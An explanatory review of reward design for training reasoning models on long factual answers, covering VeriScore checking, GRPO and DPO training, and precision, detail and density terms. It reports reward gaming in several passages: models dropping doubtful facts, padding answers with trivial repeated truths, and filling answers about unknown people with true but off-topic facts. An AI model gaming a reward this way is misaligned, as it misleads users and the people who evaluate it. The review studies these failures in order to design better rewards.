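# Detail and relevance rewards in training reasoning models for factual long answers

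## How long answers are checked for accuracy and how models are trained on the result

Language models that answer factual questions at length often mix true statements with false ones. Developers try to reduce the false ones by having a program check the model's answers against evidence and give each a score, called the reward. Training then makes high-scoring answers more likely. If the reward measures only accuracy, a model can raise it by saying less or by stating true things that are beside the point. In the 2025 study *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues at Meta and the University of Washington proposed a reward based on how much of an answer the evidence supports, how many supported facts it contains, and whether a second language model prefers it to a reference answer.

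The model they trained is a reasoning model, which writes out its thinking before its answer. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), such models learn through reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, to produce a long chain of thought, try different strategies and recognise mistakes before responding. The method has worked best in mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check. A program can compare a final number with the known solution, or run the code and check the output.

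Nothing comparable exists for a question such as "What is the Bellevue Hospital Center?" One good answer might cover the hospital's founding and location, another its psychiatric wards, and the two might have almost no sentences in common. A bad answer can also look much like a good one. When Chen and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, this question, it invented a founder and founding date for the hospital and listed the philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine among its psychiatrists, all in the same confident format as the true parts. Asking another language model whether the whole answer is correct does not solve the problem, because even the best models judge long answers unreliably and make up facts themselves. So the usual approach is to split the answer into pieces and check those.

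### VeriScore

Most of the work discussed here relies on VeriScore, a four-step checking method that Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) introduced in *VERISCORE*.

The first step is extraction, in which a language model goes through the answer sentence by sentence, with up to three earlier sentences and one later one for context, and writes out each checkable statement, or claim, so that it makes sense on its own. Song and colleagues define a claim as a single event or state together with the details needed to identify it, so "Jensen Huang founded NVIDIA in 1993 in California, U.S." is one claim, not three. The extractor skips opinions, advice and fiction. Two earlier methods, FActScore and SAFE, extracted everything, including statements like "3.2 is a number", so answers lost points for sentences nobody could check. Human raters who compared the claim lists preferred VeriScore's to SAFE's 93% of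 the time.

VeriScore then sends each claim to Google as a query and keeps up to ten results. For each result, it saves the title, the link and the short snippet that Google displays, but not the page itself.

In the third step, a verifier model reads the claim alongside the search results and labels it supported or unsupported. A claim is supported only if the results back every part of it. If they confirm the founder and the year but not California, the claim is unsupported. The unsupported label covers both contradicted and inconclusive claims. Song and colleagues merged these categories because contradictions were rare. Of 320 claims they had people label by hand, 176 were supported, 9 were contradicted, and 135 were inconclusive. An unsupported claim is therefore usually one that the search failed to settle, and some unsupported claims are true.

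The last step is to count the claims in an answer (T) and the number of those that are supported (F). Factual precision is F/T, and the detail level is F. An answer with 20 claims, 15 of them supported, has a precision of 75% and a detail level of 15. The original VeriScore also estimates recall, or completeness, by dividing F by the median number of claims that models produce on the same kind of prompt, with a cap at 1. It then combines precision and recall into one figure. Chen and colleagues dropped this step because they considered the median a semi-arbitrary guess at how many facts a complete answer needs. They report F directly.

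The evidence is the weakest part of these checks. In an example from Song and colleagues, the verifier rejected a claim that Japanese people encountered tigers as stuffed animals before the Meiji era because no search snippet mentioned the stuffed tigers and the era together. Snippets are a poor source for that sort of connection. In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) make the same criticism of SAFE, which also relies on snippets. SAFE can reject a true claim if the evidence is deep in a page, and accept a false one if a snippet is loosely worded. They built a checker that fetches full texts, including PDFs. In a small test of about 120 claims, it agreed with human annotators 87.9% of the time on whether a source supports a claim, compared with 81.8% for SAFE.

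This matters more when the measure is used as a training reward. A model trained on VeriScore learns to make claims that a snippet can confirm, which overlaps heavily with making true claims but is a different skill. Chen and colleagues list as a limitation that training against one checker may fit the model to that checker's quirks. They also did not have people validate their results, citing an estimated cost of $4 per answer. *Only Say What You Know* (2026), a later paper on long-form accuracy, still uses VeriScore as its main metric, with GPT-5 as the underlying model.

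### Did reasoning make models less accurate?

Before training any models, Chen and colleagues compared two open reasoning models with their non-reasoning counterparts on six sets of prompts that call for long factual answers. The sets included requests for biographies of people with Wikipedia pages, questions from the LongFact benchmark about specific objects, and fact-seeking requests that real users had typed into chatbots.

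| Model | Type | Average factual precision | Average detail level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | non-reasoning | 51.4% | 21.9 |
| QwQ-32B | reasoning | 38.3% | 27.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | non-reasoning | 55.0% | 30.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | reasoning | 44.7% | 27.0 |

Both reasoning models had lower precision on all six benchmarks. QwQ-32B gave more supported claims per answer, while DeepSeek-R1 gave fewer. Chen and colleagues hypothesize that precision fell because developers had trained these models mainly on mathematics and code, with rewards that did not measure factual accuracy. They did not test this. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) found the same pattern on three other benchmarks and traced most of the errors it examined by hand to faulty reasoning steps.

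These are 2025 results on models that newer ones have since replaced, and the newer measurements are mixed. In August 2025 OpenAI published error rates for several of its models on LongFact's questions about objects, answered without web access. Its reasoning model o3 got 7.9% of claims wrong, against 1.1% for the non-reasoning GPT-4o, which is the same gap again. For the reasoning version of GPT-5 the figure was 1.4%. OpenAI had made fewer factual errors a specific aim of GPT-5's training, and on this test the penalty for reasoning almost disappeared within one generation. (OpenAI used o3 with a browser as its checker, so these rates are not comparable with the precision figures in the table.)

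Fan and colleagues tested later models on conversations about legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and code. This material was much harder, and most claims needed a valid citation. Thinking lowered GPT-5's average hallucination rate from 71.8% to 64.8%, and GPT-5.2's from 58.8% to 53.8%. DeepSeek-V3.2's rate barely changed, at 75.8% without thinking and 76.8% with it. More thinking did not reliably lower the rate. On the legal questions, GPT-5.2's rate was 46.4% with no reasoning, 28.8% at the low setting, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high.

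Two other benchmarks also test whether reasoning increases hallucination, though not with long answers of this kind. *HalluWorld* (2026) reports almost identical hallucination rates for GPT-5.5 with reasoning off (4.8%) and on (4.8% to 5.0%), and slightly higher rates for Claude Sonnet 4.6 with reasoning on (7.7% to 8.1%) than off (7.2%). *PhantomBench* (2026) finds more hallucination in reasoning models than in non-reasoning ones, but no increase when the same model gets a larger reasoning budget. According to a survey, *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), it is still disputed whether reasoning models that have gone through a complete training pipeline hallucinate more.

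Some models lose accuracy with a thinking passage and others gain, so the passage itself is unlikely to explain the losses. The difference seems to come from how developers trained the models. That leaves open the question Chen and colleagues asked, whether training for accuracy can teach a model to use its thinking passage to get facts right.

### The training prompts and the first stage

Chen and colleagues started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model that invented a hospital founder. They call it the base model, meaning only that factuality training starts from it. It had already been trained to follow instructions, but it was not a reasoning model.

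The team first tried to select fact-seeking training questions from WildChat, a large collection of real conversations with chatbots, but the language model they used for sorting let through too many poor prompts. So they had another model, Llama 4, write new questions. Each time, they gave it a few real user prompts from WildChat to show what people ask, and a couple of LongFact questions to show what requires factual knowledge. This produced 7,000 synthetic prompts. Typical examples are how credit card interest works and why some materials conduct electricity better than others. The team set aside 3,000 for a first stage of training and 4,000 for reinforcement learning.

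The first stage was supervised fine-tuning, in which developers adjust a model to make a set of example outputs more likely. The base model itself wrote the examples. Chen and colleagues gave it two handwritten demonstrations of a thinking passage followed by an answer, one about the Haymarket Riot of 1886 and one about a French cave with prehistoric paintings. The thinking passages recall facts, recheck dates and names, and leave out whatever remains doubtful. In the Haymarket example, the writer cannot settle how many demonstrators died at an earlier rally and decides to mention only "multiple casualties". The base model then wrote ten responses to each of the 3,000 prompts. VeriScore rated them, and for each prompt the response with the highest factual precision became the training example.

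This stage was mainly meant to teach the format and a starting habit of checking. Chen and colleagues found that reinforcement learning could produce thinking passages without this stage, but that training was then less stable and the responses were worse.

### Learning from pairs and learning from groups

From the fine-tuned model the team went on in two different ways, so as to compare them.

One method was direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one marked as better and one as worse. Training raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one, while a built-in constraint keeps the model from moving too far from its starting point. Chen and colleagues sampled ten responses to each of the 4,000 prompts and chose the pair with the widest gap in factual precision. They kept a pair only if the gap exceeded 0.1 and the two lengths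 differed by no more than about 10%. They limited the length difference because the more accurate answer tends to be shorter, and a model trained with DPO readily learns this pattern. About 3,700 pairs remained.

DPO in this form is offline. The team collected all the answers before training began, and the model learned from that fixed set even as it changed. The other method, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), is online, so the model keeps writing new answers as it trains, and each update uses answers from the current version.

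GRPO first appeared in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each prompt the model writes a group of N answers, and each answer i receives a reward Rᵢ. The method then compares every reward with the group's average:

Aᵢ = Rᵢ − (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_N) / N

The result, Aᵢ, is the answer's advantage. Suppose four answers earn rewards of 0.60, 0.70, 0.80 and 0.90. The average is 0.75, so the advantages are −0.15, −0.05, +0.05 and +0.15. The update makes the last two answers more likely and the first two less likely, in proportion to the size of the advantage, with a limit on how far any single step can go. Only differences within the group matter, so if all four answers earn the same reward, whether high or low, every advantage is zero and the rewards contribute nothing to the update.

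The usual version of GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, as the formula in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) shows. Chen and colleagues only subtract the average, following a variant called Dr. GRPO. *OR Else* (2026) explains that this variant corrects a bias in the original method that can favour longer responses. Without the division, the strength of the training signal depends on the absolute size of the differences between rewards, so a group with nearly equal rewards produces only a weak signal.

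Chen and colleagues had the model write four answers per prompt, which is a small group. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), developers often run GRPO with many samples per prompt because it scores each answer relative to the others. With only four, one unusual answer can noticeably shift the average.

### Making the check fast enough

Online training requires a score for every new answer before the next update, and the original VeriScore was far too slow for that. *VeriFastScore* (Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports that a typical answer has 14 sentences and yields 23 claims, so VeriScore needs 14 calls to the extractor, 23 searches and 23 calls to the verifier. These 60 operations take around 100 seconds.

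Chen and colleagues report that the original checking method takes about 2 minutes per answer. They cut this to under 5 seconds by keeping the same steps but handling many items at once within each one. The extractor receives all the sentences of an answer in one batch, the verifier receives all the claims in another, and the searches run in parallel. A larger model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, does both the extraction and the verification, with eight copies spread over 32 graphics processors, as many as the team used for the training updates. Checking 16,000 answers (four for each of 4,000 prompts) one after another would take about 22 days at 2 minutes each and about 22 hours at 5 seconds each.

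Rajendhran and colleagues pursued the same goal differently, by training one small model to extract and verify all of an answer's claims in a single pass. This made the process 6.6 times faster. The model's scores for individual answers correlated with VeriScore's at 0.80, so the faster method only approximates VeriScore.

### The reward

With a fast checker in place, Chen and colleagues could give each answer the following reward during GRPO:

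R = F/(T + 1) + λ · log(1 + F) + μ · (1 if the grader prefers the answer, otherwise 0)

The first term is factual precision, with 1 added to the total number of claims to avoid dividing by zero when an answer makes none. The second is the detail term. The third is the relevance reward, for which a grader (a language model prompted to judge answers) compares the response with a reference answer from the base model and picks the better one. The weights λ and μ set how much the second and third terms count relative to the first. The team trained versions with different weights, including zero, to see what each term did.

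The earlier answer had 15 supported claims out of 20. If the grader prefers it, and λ is 0.01 and μ is 0.1 (two of the values the team used), the terms are 0.714, 0.028 and 0.1, for a total reward of about 0.84.

A response that lacks a properly marked thinking passage and answer gets a reward of −1, whatever it contains. VeriScore and the grader score only the answer, so a mistake in the thinking passage doesn't lower the reward unless it carries over into the answer.

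For the final tests, the team replaced the Llama-3.3-70B checker with the smaller extractor and verifier that Song and colleagues had trained for VeriScore, and replaced the 8-billion-parameter base model with GPT-4o as grader. This made it less likely that a model would score well merely because it had learned to suit the checker and grader used in training. The precaution is limited because the test checker still follows VeriScore's procedure and relies on Google's snippets.

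## Why a reward for accuracy alone can favour saying less

Factual precision is usually the largest term in this reward. Chen and colleagues added the other two terms because of the problems they expected from rewarding precision alone. Precision doesn't measure what an answer leaves out. A model is right more often about the facts it is surer of, so leaving out the doubtful ones raises precision, and training on precision should make short answers more likely. As Chen and colleagues point out, a model can produce one correct fact far more easily than fifty without a mistake, yet both answers have a precision of 100%.

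Good evidence supports the early steps of this argument, but the conclusion is less secure because it depends on the exact reward formula and on how developers pick their training examples.

### Precision ignores omissions

In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) introduced a metric that splits biographies into short factual statements and checks them against Wikipedia. They warned that a model could score higher by writing fewer facts or by often declining to answer, since the metric leaves refusals out of the average. One of their examples is a biography of Mary I of England that has high precision even though it explains how she lost her place in the line of succession without explaining how she regained it and became queen.

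Comparing models by precision alone also misses how much each one says. Min and colleagues found that two small open models, Alpaca 7B and Vicuna 7B, both had a precision of around 40%. Alpaca's biographies averaged 17 claims and Vicuna's 46, so Vicuna's contained more than twice as many correct facts and more than twice as many errors. Some newer evaluations therefore add a second score. *Beyond Precision* (2026) also measures factual recall, which is how fully an answer covers the relevant facts in documents retrieved for the question.

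*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) reports a more extreme case, from a comparison of five published methods retrained on the same base model. FAITH, a method trained on short questions with very short answers, had the highest precision on biographies, at 37.4%, compared with 35.1% for the untrained model. But its biographies were a single sentence long and had 0.4 supported claims on average, compared with 12.0 in the untrained model's. On a second set of prompts, most of FAITH's answers contained no checkable claim. The paper gave these answers a precision of zero, which put FAITH's average at 10.1%. Excluding them would have put it at 78.1%.

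### Why longer answers contain more errors

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4o for biographies of about 100 to 500 words. Precision fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at 500. For descriptions of things other than people, it fell from 98.1% at 100 words to 96.9% at 500.

Doubtful facts are only one possible cause, so the team also tested whether early mistakes lead to later ones and whether having more preceding text lowers accuracy. For the first test, they put errors into the opening sentence of a biography, for example by moving Harrison Ford's date of birth by a year and a day, and had the model continue from there. Precision in the rest of the biography was 91.2%, compared with 90.8% after the original opening. For the second, a 200-word section on a person's career was about equally accurate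 whether the section before it ran to 100 words or 400.

Precision fell when the model had to write more about one subject. It was 82.5% when the model wrote 400 words on a person's early life and another 400 on their personal life, but 85.4% when it covered both subjects in 400 words. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the model uses its reliable facts first and then starts to guess. In one pair of biographies, the 100-word version gives February 2010 as the date the Indian judge Nisar Ahmad Kakru became chief justice of a state high court. The 200-word version adds a sentence that wrongly dates his appointment to 2009.

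This evidence is indirect, because the team did not measure how sure the model was of each fact. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) came closer to measuring this in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*. They turned each claim into a question, had Llama-1 7B answer it 20 times, and took the share of the most common answer as the model's confidence. They then used DPO to train the model to prefer answers with higher average confidence, without outside fact-checking. The share of correct claims in biographies rose from 56.8% to 78.3%, so the model's confidence must have been a fairly good guide to what was true. On medical questions the gain was only about one percentage point.

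A model can often raise its precision by dropping the claims it is least sure of. The gain is modest for a strong model on familiar topics. GPT-4o's precision fell by only four points when its biographies became five times as long.

### What adding 1 to the denominator changes

Chen and colleagues added 1 to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, but this also changes what the reward favours. Under F/(T + 1), one supported claim out of one scores 0.50, ten out of ten scores 0.91, and fifty out of fifty scores 0.98. Plain precision, F/T, gives all three the same score. Amatya and colleagues note that F/(T + 1) rises with the number of claims when precision stays the same, so the reward still favours detail somewhat even if the separate detail term has a weight of zero.

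The reward only weakly favours adding correct claims once an answer has more than a few. Going from ten correct claims to fifty raises it by 0.07, while a single error among the ten lowers it by 0.09.

It is possible to work out how sure a model must be of an extra claim before stating it pays off. The rule that follows is an original derivation, not a result from the papers discussed here. Take an answer with T claims, of which F are supported, and suppose the model could add one more that the verifier would accept with probability p. The expected score goes from F/(T + 1) to (F + p)/(T + 2). The second is larger when

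(F + p)(T + 1) > F(T + 2), which simplifies to p > F/(T + 1).

An extra claim therefore raises the expected score only if its chance of acceptance is higher than the answer's current score. Likewise, removing a claim helps if its chance of acceptance is lower than the score of the answer that contains it. With plain precision, the threshold is F/T, which is slightly stricter.

Suppose a model can make 10 claims about a topic with 95% confidence in each and another 20 with 70% confidence in each, and the verifier accepts them at those rates. The table shows the expected score of three answers. The last column uses an all-or-nothing reward, which gives 1 to an answer without errors and 0 to any other.

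| Answer | Expected supported claims | F/T | F/(T + 1) | All-or-nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of the 95% facts | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.95 |
| All ten 95% facts | 9.5 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| All thirty facts | 23.5 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.0005 |

Under plain precision, an answer with ten reliable facts scores no higher than an answer with one. Smoothed precision scores the ten higher, which removes the incentive to state only one. But it still favours leaving out the other twenty claims, although 14 of them would probably have been correct. Once the ten are in the answer, adding another claim raises the expected score only if its chance of being correct is above 0.86, and the chance for each of the twenty is only 0.70.

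The result is different for a topic on which the model has fewer reliable facts. If it had only two facts at 95%, stating just those would score 0.63, and adding the twenty 70% facts would raise the score to 0.69. An answer with no claims scores zero, so smoothed precision also favours guessing over admitting ignorance.

The threshold a claim must pass to raise the score also changes during training. Before training, an average answer from Chen and colleagues' base model had 23.5 supported and 22.1 unsupported claims, which puts the threshold at about 0.50. The model can then raise its score by dropping claims that are less likely than that to be supported or by adding claims that are more likely. As its precision improves, the threshold rises and fewer additional claims raise the score. The lower threshold early in training may help explain why the detail level did not fall below the base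 model's when the team trained on smoothed precision alone.

For a strong model such as GPT-4o, the added 1 can determine whether a shorter or longer biography scores higher. If GPT-4o's biographies contained ten claims per 100 words, the 100-word version would have a smoothed score of 0.86 and the 500-word version 0.89, so the longer one would score higher despite its lower precision. With 22 claims per 100 words, roughly what Min and colleagues found in ChatGPT's biographies, the shorter one would score slightly higher, at 0.904 against 0.897. Whether the reward favours shorter or longer answers can thus depend on how finely the checker divides them into claims.

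### When one error costs everything

All-or-nothing rewards, which an answer earns only if every claim is correct, push the model much more strongly towards short answers. Each added claim is another chance to make an error, so it can't raise the expected reward, however confident the model is. If each claim is 95% likely to be correct and errors are independent, an answer with 10 claims has a 60% chance of being free of errors, and one with 30 claims has a 21% chance.

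Treating errors in different facts as independent is a reasonable approximation. Zhao and colleagues found a correlation of only about 0.1 between errors in neighbouring facts, and no statistically significant correlation between errors in facts further apart. Because of the small positive correlation, a long answer is slightly more likely to be flawless than it would be if errors were independent.

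Tong Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) used a reward of this kind in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*. (Xilun Chen led the work on the combined reward.) Their version is more lenient than the one in the calculation above, because an answer fails only if the verifier finds that the retrieved documents contradict it. A claim that the documents neither confirm nor contradict does not make the answer fail. If contradictions were as rare as the 9 in 320 claims that Song and colleagues found, an answer with 30 claims would pass about 42% of the time.

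An answer that says "I don't know" earns the full reward, so the reward itself does not keep answers detailed. Instead, a penalty for moving too far from the starting model does this. When Chen, Asai and colleagues made the penalty too weak, the answers became too short to be useful.

### Fewer words, fewer claims and fewer correct claims

Chen and colleagues write that earlier studies tended to find shorter, less detailed answers after training for precision. Two of those studies, from 2023 and 2024, used models that are now several generations old, but the studies remain useful because they counted correct and incorrect claims separately.

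Tian and colleagues sampled several answers to each prompt and used DPO to train the model to prefer the answer with the higher truthfulness score in every pair. In one version the score was the share of claims that Wikipedia supported, and in the other the model's own confidence. Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *FLAME*, used a larger model, Llama-2 70B, and paired its most accurate answer to a prompt with its least accurate. Neither team required the two answers in a pair to be similar in length. The table compares each model before and after this DPO training.

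| Study and prompts | Average length | All claims | Correct claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tian and colleagues, biographies, pairs ranked by Wikipedia support | not reported | 25.9 → 18.6 | 13.8 → 14.8 |
| Tian and colleagues, biographies, pairs ranked by confidence | not reported | 25.9 → 13.5 | 13.8 → 10.6 |
| Lin and colleagues, biographies | 1,221 → 1,166 | 47.9 → 43.7 | 21.1 → 19.8 |
| Lin and colleagues, fact-seeking instructions (Alpaca Fact) | 969 → 1,192 | 45.7 → 36.5 | 16.7 → 17.5 |
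| Lin and colleagues, knowledge questions (FAVA) | 912 → 1,104 | 47.0 → 35.9 | 21.2 → 20.0 |

The total number of claims fell in every row. The number of correct claims fell clearly only in the row where Tian and colleagues had ranked the answers by confidence, and changed by less than 10% in the others. Answer length did not rise and fall with either count. On the Alpaca Fact instructions, Lin and colleagues' model wrote 23% longer answers with 20% fewer claims, yet slightly more of those claims were correct.

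An answer can get shorter in several ways, which affect the reader differently. The model can cut padding and repetition without losing information. It can also drop claims that were mostly false, which is the purpose of the training. The omission argument is about the loss of correct claims. The difference also shows up in all-or-nothing training, where Chen, Asai and colleagues saw total claims on biographies drop from 30.0 to 13.6 while correct ones fell only from 8.8 to 8.6.

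Averages can also hide losses on particular topics. Lin and colleagues compared model-written biographies of a well-known actor, Ji Sung, and an obscure one, Marianne McAndrew. A model with ordinary instruction-following training wrote a detailed biography of McAndrew with many false statements. A model that also had factuality training wrote a fairly short one, but still wrote at length about Ji Sung. This fits the idea that models leave out what they are unsure of, which looks sensible here.

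### How the choice of examples can shorten answers

In Chen and colleagues' own work, the number of correct claims fell most clearly during the first training stage, before any reinforcement learning. In that stage, the model learned from the most precise of ten answers to each prompt. Average precision rose from 45.0% to 55.9%, but the average detail level fell from 23.5 to 17.5, with a drop on all six benchmarks. The selection rule may not be the only cause, because the demonstrations for this stage also showed a writer leaving out doubtful facts.

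Picking the most precise answer can favour short ones even when a model is equally sure of everything it knows. If each claim has a 60% chance of being correct, an answer with two claims is entirely correct 36% of the time, while one with twenty almost never is. Short answers are also more likely to be entirely wrong, but developers who train only on the best of ten answers discard those and tend to keep short answers that happened to be right. GRPO is less affected because it learns from the bad answers in a group as well as the good ones.

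Preference pairs can also favour saying less if developers choose the two answers with the widest gap in precision. This is another reason for the 10% limit on length differences in Chen and colleagues' DPO pairs. Suppose two answers of similar length both make 20 claims, with 16 supported in one and 10 in the other. The more precise answer then also has more correct claims, so the model learns to replace false claims rather than just delete them. Chen, Asai and colleagues used the same limit for their comparison DPO model.

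After DPO with these pairs, the detail level of Chen and colleagues' model rose from 17.5 to 25.7, slightly above the base model's. They did not report a run without the length rule, so it is unknown how much of the recovery came from that rule. The rule also controls only length, so a preferred answer with 8 supported claims out of 8 can match the length of one with 10 out of 20 by including general remarks that the checker doesn't count as claims. GRPO has no pairs to filter, so a developer who wants to protect detail has to do it mainly through the reward.

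## Scoring the detail of an answer

Developers have tried two kinds of detail reward to stop a model from saying less. The first is the number of supported claims in the answer, regardless of whether they are central, interesting or even on topic. The second is a grader's rating of how informative the answer is as a whole.

Chen and colleagues used a detail term that depends only on F, the number of supported claims that VeriScore finds. They chose this over length because a model can lengthen an answer by making things up. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, used a grader that sorted answers into three levels of information density. The two measures can give different results. An answer full of true trivia gets a high count, though a grader may find it thin. A grader may also rate an answer as rich when half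 of its details are false, while a count of supported claims would exclude those details.

### Why the count is inside a logarithm

The detail term is λ · log(1 + F), where F is the number of supported claims. Adding 1 avoids taking the logarithm of zero, which is undefined, and gives an answer with no supported claims a score of zero. Because of the logarithm, each further supported claim adds less than the one before. Chen and colleagues don't state the logarithm's base. If it is the natural logarithm, the first supported claim adds 0.69, the second 0.41, the eleventh 0.087 and the thirtieth 0.033, before multiplication by λ. Going from 9 supported claims to 19 adds as much as going from 49 to 99.

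The detail term does not penalize errors. An unsupported claim leaves F unchanged, so a guess can raise the term but not lower it. Only the precision term, F/(T + 1), where T is the total number of claims, penalizes unsupported claims. The weight λ therefore affects how doubtful a claim can be before it stops being worth adding.

Without the detail term, an extra claim raises the expected score if its chance p of passing the check is above F/(T + 1). The extension below is an original calculation, not one from Chen and colleagues. Adding the claim changes the expected reward by

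(F + p)/(T + 2) − F/(T + 1) + λ · p · ln((F + 2)/(F + 1))

The change is positive when

p > [F/(T + 1)] / [1 + λ · (T + 2) · ln((F + 2)/(F + 1))]

An answer with 29 supported claims out of 40 is close to the average for Chen and colleagues' main model. For this answer, the required confidence is 0.71 with no detail term, 0.70 with λ at 0.01, and 0.62 with λ at 0.1. The table compares these values with those for an answer twice as long and with those under a simpler reward that adds λ · F without a logarithm.

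| λ | Logarithm, 29 of 40 supported | Logarithm, 58 of 80 supported | Plain count, 29 of 40 supported | Plain count, 58 of 80 supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| 0.01 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| 0.1 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.14 | 0.08 |

With the logarithm, the confidence a model needs before adding a claim raises its expected reward hardly depends on the answer's length. As the answer grows, the value of one more claim shrinks at about the same rate as its effect on precision. With a plain count, the value stays fixed while the effect on precision shrinks, so a model can gain from wilder guesses in longer answers. For example, with a plain count and λ = 0.1, a model with 80 claims would gain by adding one that had a 10% chance of being right. Chen and colleagues say only that the logarithm discounts the count, but limiting such guesses is a good reason to use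 it.

The model still has an incentive to guess even with the logarithm, and the effect is proportionally larger on topics it knows poorly. When 10 of 40 claims are supported, setting λ to 0.1 lowers the confidence required to add a claim from 0.24 to 0.18. That is a drop of about a quarter, compared with about an eighth when 29 of 40 are supported.

The term is also not strong enough at these weights to bring back every useful claim. The model in the earlier example can state ten facts with 95% confidence and another twenty with 70%. Under smoothed precision alone, the ten-claim answer scores 0.86 and the thirty-claim answer 0.76. At λ = 0.1 the totals are about 1.10 and 1.08, so the shorter answer still scores slightly higher. The longer one scores higher only when λ is above about 0.12.

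Chen and colleagues set λ to 0 for their main model, so the detail term does not affect its results. Amatya and colleagues found the same setting in the released code. *Only Say What You Know* nevertheless includes the term in a baseline reward to prevent overly short answers.

### Where a count goes wrong

VeriScore's count includes few false claims but misses some true ones. In Amatya et al., two authors independently labelled 300 claims, half of which VeriScore had accepted and half rejected. Where the two agreed, 97% of VeriScore's acceptances were correct, but only 65% of its rejections were. The count is also noisy, as two scoring runs on the same answers produced identical lists of claims less than half the time. The more serious problem is that the count gives every supported claim the same value.

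A checker can extract several overlapping claims from one fact. *CORE* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a sentence about Michael Collins, the command module pilot for Apollo 11 in 1969. A checker could extract the whole statement, the same statement without the year, that he was a command module pilot, and that he was a pilot. If the first claim is true, so are the other three. For an answer that already has 29 supported claims out of 40, counting the sentence as four claims instead of one would raise smoothed precision by 0.026 instead of 0.007 and, with λ at 0.1, the detail term by 0.013 instead of 0.003.

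VeriScore's definition of a claim discourages this, because it keeps an event together with its details. But it doesn't remove repeated claims. In a biography that Amatya and colleagues examined, VeriScore twice counted the statement that Jessie Mae Brown Beavers was a community leader, and counted her being an activist as a separate claim. In a biography of the singer Mindy Smith, it counted bare song titles from a list as supported claims.

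Trivial truths also count toward the detail score. Jiang and colleagues note that a biography repeating "Biden is a human" ten times would have perfect precision. If the checker extracted every repeat, the detail level would be 10, the same as for ten separate facts about his career. They also trained models to produce obvious and repetitive statements. The models reached over 80% precision on popular metrics while conveying no substantial knowledge.

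Their remedy, CORE, filters the claims before checking them. It keeps a set in which no claim follows from another, and gives more weight to claims that are hard to predict from obvious statements, such as "the subject exists" or "the subject is a person". Of the four claims about Collins, only the most detailed would remain. Chen and colleagues' reward has no such filter, though a developer could add one between extraction and verification.

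Filtering out repeats does little to remove true statements about a different subject. In an early experiment, Chen and colleagues asked their model who Leon Wildes was. It replied that he was an immigration attorney, said that it had few details about his work, and then stated many correct facts about immigration law. Amatya and colleagues saw the same behaviour when they trained a model with this method. Asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, their model said it had no information about him and then described what garden designers do. The answer had a smoothed precision of 0.93, which requires at least 13 supported claims. A detail term with λ at 0.1 would have added another 0.26 or more. A filter for repeats would keep both the statement that garden designers consider the climate and the statement that they consider the soil, because these are different facts.

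The count also works badly for a question that needs a single fact, such as the year of the first Moon landing. Suppose one answer gives only the year and another adds nine correct facts about the mission. With λ at 0.1, the short answer scores 0.50 for precision and 0.07 for detail, and the long one scores 0.91 and 0.24. The long answer gets about twice the total reward, mostly because of the 1 in the precision term's denominator. The logarithm doesn't fix this, because its returns diminish from the first claim onward rather than from the point where the asker has what they need. The first unnecessary facts therefore add more to the reward than later ones.

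A cap on the number of rewarded facts would solve this if developers knew where to set it. The recall estimate that Chen and colleagues dropped from VeriScore stops rising after K supported claims. K is meant to be the number of facts the asker cares about, so with K at 1 the nine extra facts would earn nothing. *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) can set K exactly because its tasks supply a list of the claims an answer should include. Open questions have no such list, so developers have to choose K. Amatya and colleagues found that changing K could move a combined score of precision and recall by more than 0.1 for identical answers.

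### Asking a grader for a density score

A judgment of informativeness could replace or supplement the count. In *On-Policy Self-Alignment with Fine-grained Knowledge Feedback for Hallucination Mitigation* (2024), the model splits its own answer into statements and rates each one for truthfulness and informativeness, so a trivial truth can earn less than a useful one. Wang and colleagues instead have a grader rate the whole answer.

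Wang and colleagues, at Peking University and Xiaomi, trained two open reasoning models, MiMo-7B-RL-0530 and Qwen3-4B, on a mix of short-answer and long-answer questions. Some of the long-answer questions were about a supplied web document. For the rest, the team took trivia questions that MiMo-7B answered correctly on some but not all of eight attempts, and had a language model rewrite them as open-ended questions. The checker saw the source documents for these rewritten questions, but the model in training did not.

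Long answers received this reward:

reward = (1 if every claim is supported, otherwise 0) − 0.2 × format penalty − 0.2 × density penalty

GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, was both the checker and the grader. The format penalty applied to faults such as garbled text or meaningless repetition. The density penalty was 1 for an answer that addressed the question but added nothing, 0.5 for one with some additional relevant information, and 0 for a rich and comprehensive one. An otherwise flawless answer could therefore earn 0.8, 0.9 or 1 respectively. The accuracy check was stricter than the all-or-nothing reward of Chen, Asai and colleagues, because an answer also failed if the evidence neither confirmed nor contradicted one of its claims.

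A difference of 0.2 is small compared with losing the whole accuracy reward. Suppose each claim has an independent 95% chance of passing. A bare answer with one claim has an expected reward of 0.95 − 0.2 = 0.75. A rich answer does better only if the chance that all its claims pass is above 75%, which limits it to five claims. At 99% per claim, the limit is 23. By this calculation, which is not in the paper, the density penalty discourages the model from dropping detail only when it is almost certain of every claim.

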